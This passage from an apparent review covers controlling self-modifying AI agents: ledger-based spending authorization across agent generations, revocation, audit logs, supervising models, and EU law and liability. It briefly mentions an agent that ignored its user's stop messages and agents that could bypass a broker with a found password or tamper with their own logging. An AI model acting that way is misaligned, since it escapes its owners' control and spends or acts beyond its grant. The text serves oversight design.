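Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, put the limit on the family instead. They call each version of the agent a *generation*. A ledger outside the agents' control gives every generation a new serial number, a single parent and a share of the grant. A *broker*, which is software between the agents and services such as the payment system, checks the ledger before each protected action. If $c$ is what all generations have spent so far, $b_g$ is what an active generation $g$ can still spend, and $G$ is the original grant, then the ledger ensures that

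$$c + \sum_{g\ \text{active}} b_g \leq G$$

Four rules maintain this limit as the agents change:

- When a new version *replaces* an old one, the ledger activates the new one and disables the old one in a single step. The new version gets at most what the old one had left.
- When an agent *forks*, the ledger disables the parent, and the children divide what it had left.
- When someone *rolls back* to old code, the result counts as a new generation. Money already spent stays spent, and old approvals don't come back.
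- When someone *revokes* an ancestor's authority, all its descendants lose theirs. A descendant that was offline finds out at its next request, because the broker checks its whole ancestry.

In the shop, the week might go like this:

| Event | Spent so far | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: agent A receives the grant | \$0 | A: \$100 |
| A pays \$25 in refunds | \$25 | A: \$75 |
| A forks into B, for billing refunds, and C, for delivery refunds | \$25 | B: \$45, C: \$30 |
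| B pays \$20 | \$45 | B: \$25, C: \$30 |
| The owner replaces B with D, which runs A's original code | \$45 | D: \$25, C: \$30 |
| The owner revokes A's authority | \$45 | Nothing |

D runs the same code that could spend \$100 on Monday, but it can spend only \$25.

B and C handle different refunds because Zhu and Wang's prototype lets only one active agent hold each kind of permission. Their general model allows several holders if the grant provides for them. In both versions, agents can cooperate but can't combine their permissions. If C may read customers' addresses and B may write to outside companies, neither may send the addresses to a company unless its own permission covers that whole action.

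A new version can't approve itself. A person or program under separate control has to approve it, and a copy of the new version under another name doesn't qualify. To start again after revoking A, the owner needs a new grant, which the ledger accepts only when no agent from the old family is active.

Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold through any sequence of such changes, given ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action goes through the broker. For example, an agent that found the password to the shop's bank account could bypass the broker and ignore the ledger. The proof also doesn't cover whether the approvals are sound, so a careless reviewer can still approve a bad version.

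To test the prototype, the researchers wrote 32 cases, 14 of which the system should allow. They compared it with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Harmless cases allowed (of 14) | Violations refused (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 | 0 |
| Any change to the program ends permission | 0 | 18 |
| Each version must stay under a fixed ceiling | 14 | 15 |
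| Revoking a delegation also revokes those below it | 14 | 9 |
| Full ledger | 14 | 18 |

Because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the perfect score shows that the ledger enforces its own rules, but not how often real agents would break them. The fixed ceiling scores nearly as well, but it misses three violations, including the copied budget, which doubles with every fork.

The researchers also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points. Exactly one version was active after each interruption, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in 4. In another test, they used the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool to change a copy of its program. The ledger activated the copy and rejected the original's next request. The researchers chose the edit themselves and didn't run the system's evolution.

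The prototype identifies a generation by eight items, including its code, its model and its policy for managing memory, but not the notes in that memory. An agent that rewrites only its notes therefore remains the same generation, a gap that matters for most self-calling agents. A developer could add the notes to the list, but an agent that writes new notes at every step would then need a new approval at every step. Using the transition envelope to determine which new notes matter seems more practical.

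### Stopping work that has already left the agent

Summer Yue's agent ignored her stop messages, but even an agent that obeys can leave work running. Suppose C places a refund in a payment company's queue on Friday afternoon. The owner then successfully cancels the task, ends C's process and revokes its access token. The payment company still pays the refund on Saturday because it is already in the queue.

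Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why cancelling a task, ending a process or revoking a token isn't enough to stop an agent's work. A confirmed cancellation may mean only that a service received the request. The end of a process doesn't show that the work it handed off has stopped. A revoked token doesn't stop a job that used the token earlier and won't check it again.

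The proposed solution has two parts. A *cut* in the ledger prevents anyone from creating new work under the old permission. A *fence* at each service that could still act, such as the payment system, then rejects work that already exists. In tests, a late action went through in both cases that used only a cancellation and in the one case that used only a cut. The service rejected the action in both cases that used a cut and a fence. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process still using outdated information. The tests were simulations on one computer with no real payment service.

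The system then reports that nothing more can happen under the old permission, that something still can, or that the answer is unknown. If a service offers no way to check or block its queue, the answer stays unknown however long the owner waits. If C also works for a second shop under a separate grant, that work can continue. The fence does not reverse a refund that went out before it was in place.

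### What a log has to hold

To find out who is responsible for a bad action, someone has to reconstruct how it happened. In the complaint sorter's case, an ordinary log would show that the third call emailed Dana, but not that the second call had dropped the rule against it.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the scaffold write a record whenever information moves from one place to another. They identify eight such transfers, including compaction, writing to memory, delegating a task and acting on the world. Each record contains:

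- the time, session and step, along with a *hash* of the previous record, a short code that reveals any later change to it
- who or what acted, on whose authority, under which approval, and how often the agent has already used that approval
- hashes of the text that went in and the text that came out, with labels for where it came from and how far to trust it
- the rules in force, the checks that ran and their results
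- for actions and rollbacks, which saved versions of the files, conversation and memory belong together

An investigator could start from the email to Dana, see that it had no approval, and follow the hashes back to the second call's summary. The record of that summary would list "Don't contact anyone" among the rules the summary had left out. The count of approvals matters because an agent that restarts or retries can use a single approval several times.

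In a test on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault, the full records identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. A log of tool calls identified it in 16.7%, and a standard tracing format in 10.8%. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the new records identified it in only 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose, so the 98.3% figure would probably be lower for faults nobody expected. The records are small, at about half a megabyte per thousand transfers, excluding the full texts. But the scaffold has to call a model to check whether a paraphrased rule has kept its meaning.

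The method also depends on nobody tampering with the scaffold. If an agent can edit its scaffold, the logging has to run outside it, and each record should include the generation that produced it. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent that keeps permanent logs of this general kind. The agent produced 24,035 log entries over 23 days, and its operator can trace any fact or task in its memory to the cycle that created it. With that many entries, an investigator needs good search tools as well as a complete record.

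### Stepping in before an irreversible action

A supervisor who watches the agent work might prevent the mistake. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how well AI models do this. They recorded agents handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online retailer. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 would have failed without intervention, but the supervisor didn't know which.

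Because the simulation can return to any earlier moment, the researchers could measure the effect of each intervention. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action, then compared the success rates. They also showed most of the same models the complete failed runs and asked each for the one action that would have fixed the problem.

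| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, live | Gain when told afterwards | Interventions in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 47.1 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 32.3 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 37.1 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 45.2 points | 3 |

Although GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best supervisors at explaining failures, it was the worst at preventing them. It tended to step in early and have the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. A developer who picks a supervisor by how well it explains old failures could therefore choose badly. The two best live supervisors wrote the most at each decision. DeepSeek produced about 79,000 tokens per run, compared with fewer than 9,000 for Sol.

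Canale and Soulis selected runs in which fairly small models failed repeatedly, so failures were far more common than in most real work. If only 50 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, Gemini would intervene in about 48 of those and about 76 of the other 950, assuming the same rates. The false alarms did almost no harm in this simulation, but they would take up people's time if each one needed human review. The agents' mistakes were also unintentional, so the results don't show how well a supervisor would handle an agent that was trying to evade it.

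### Does approval defeat the purpose?

One obvious objection to all this checking is that people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves. The runs in *ReplayRCA* contained 17 irreversible actions on average. A business with 100 such runs a day would have to answer 1,700 requests, which would take about 14 hours at 30 seconds each. People faced with that many requests soon approve them without reading them, a problem that Zhang and Zhang call consent fatigue.

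The owner can decide in advance by setting a ceiling once, and software then compares each refund with it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside a user's accounts, recommends limiting each permission to one task, letting the user withdraw it, and requiring extra confirmation only for high-risk actions.

The system can also request permission when the agent changes instead of each time it acts. It then needs some tolerance for harmless changes, since a rule that ended permission after any edit blocked all 14 harmless cases in Zhu and Wang's test.

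A supervising model could choose which actions a person sees. In the example of 1,000 runs, a person who approved every irreversible action would get about 17,000 requests, while one who reviewed only Gemini's interventions would get about 124. Many failures would remain, though, because Gemini's interventions raised success on the failing runs by less than half.

None of these replies removes the risk of wasteful spending below the ceiling. An agent with \$100 to spend can waste all of it on the wrong customers without breaking any limit. The owner has to set the ceiling at a loss the shop can bear and accept that a low ceiling will interrupt useful work.

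### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives most duties to two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes isn't a deployer.

The rules most relevant to a chain of successors apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit:

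- On logs, Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- On human oversight, Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. A button that ends a process but leaves a refund in a queue may not meet that standard.
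- On *substantial modification*, the Act covers a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and a deployer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

Under the Act's exception for systems that continue to learn in use, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider decided on it beforehand and documented it. This works much like a transition envelope. A provider could list the edits an agent may make to itself, and an edit outside the list could call for a new assessment. But the Act is written for modifications made by a company or person, and it has no rule for deciding who made a change that the agent chose on its own.

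Most of these duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. As of December 2026, these duties are in force:

- Providers and deployers must support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems.
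- Providers of general-purpose models have had their own obligations since August 2025, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) sets out.
- Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December to start marking that content as AI-generated.
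- Some AI practices are illegal, and the Slovenian regulator's page, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, notes that further bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The lamp shop's agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the owner to keep a log of its successors even after 2027. If the agent emailed Dana, though, the transparency rule would already apply. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, an exemption that probably covers experiments like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

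### Who would pay?

The AI Act has no rule on who must compensate a customer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so that depends mostly on general law.

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition, which requires an agent to consent to act for someone else and under that person's control. Software can't consent and has no money to pay damages, so courts will probably treat it as a tool and look for the person or company behind it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about fares from the chatbot.

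A customer harmed by the Friday agent would probably start with the shop, which is the deployer. The shop might then try to recover the money from someone else, depending on what the log shows:

| What the log shows | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The developer's compaction dropped a rule that its documentation promised to keep | The developer, unless the contract limits its liability |
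| The shop removed the spending limit or ignored a warning | The shop |
| An employee told the agent to pay | The shop, which usually answers for what its staff do at work |
| A private user of the agent gave the harmful instruction | That user, and perhaps the developer if the agent should have refused |

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a developer's argument that the Friday program isn't the one it sold looks weak if the developer built the agent to rewrite itself. The directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, counts its ability to keep learning as a factor in whether it is defective, and holds manufacturers liable for defects that arise from changes under their control. The argument is stronger if the shop made a substantial modification outside the developer's control, because the shop may then count as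 the manufacturer. The directive covers injury and damage to property or private data, but a refund to the wrong customer is a purely financial loss, so a claim for it would depend on contract or national law.

Shah and Kathrotia point out that finding the technical cause of a failure is different from deciding who is legally responsible, so even a perfect log may not settle a dispute. They cite a mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents, which found that no rule for dividing responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once when the team is autonomous enough and its members keep influencing one another. The shop and the developer can avoid part of the dispute by agreeing on Monday who sets the ceiling, who keeps the log and who must respond when the monitor suspends the grant.
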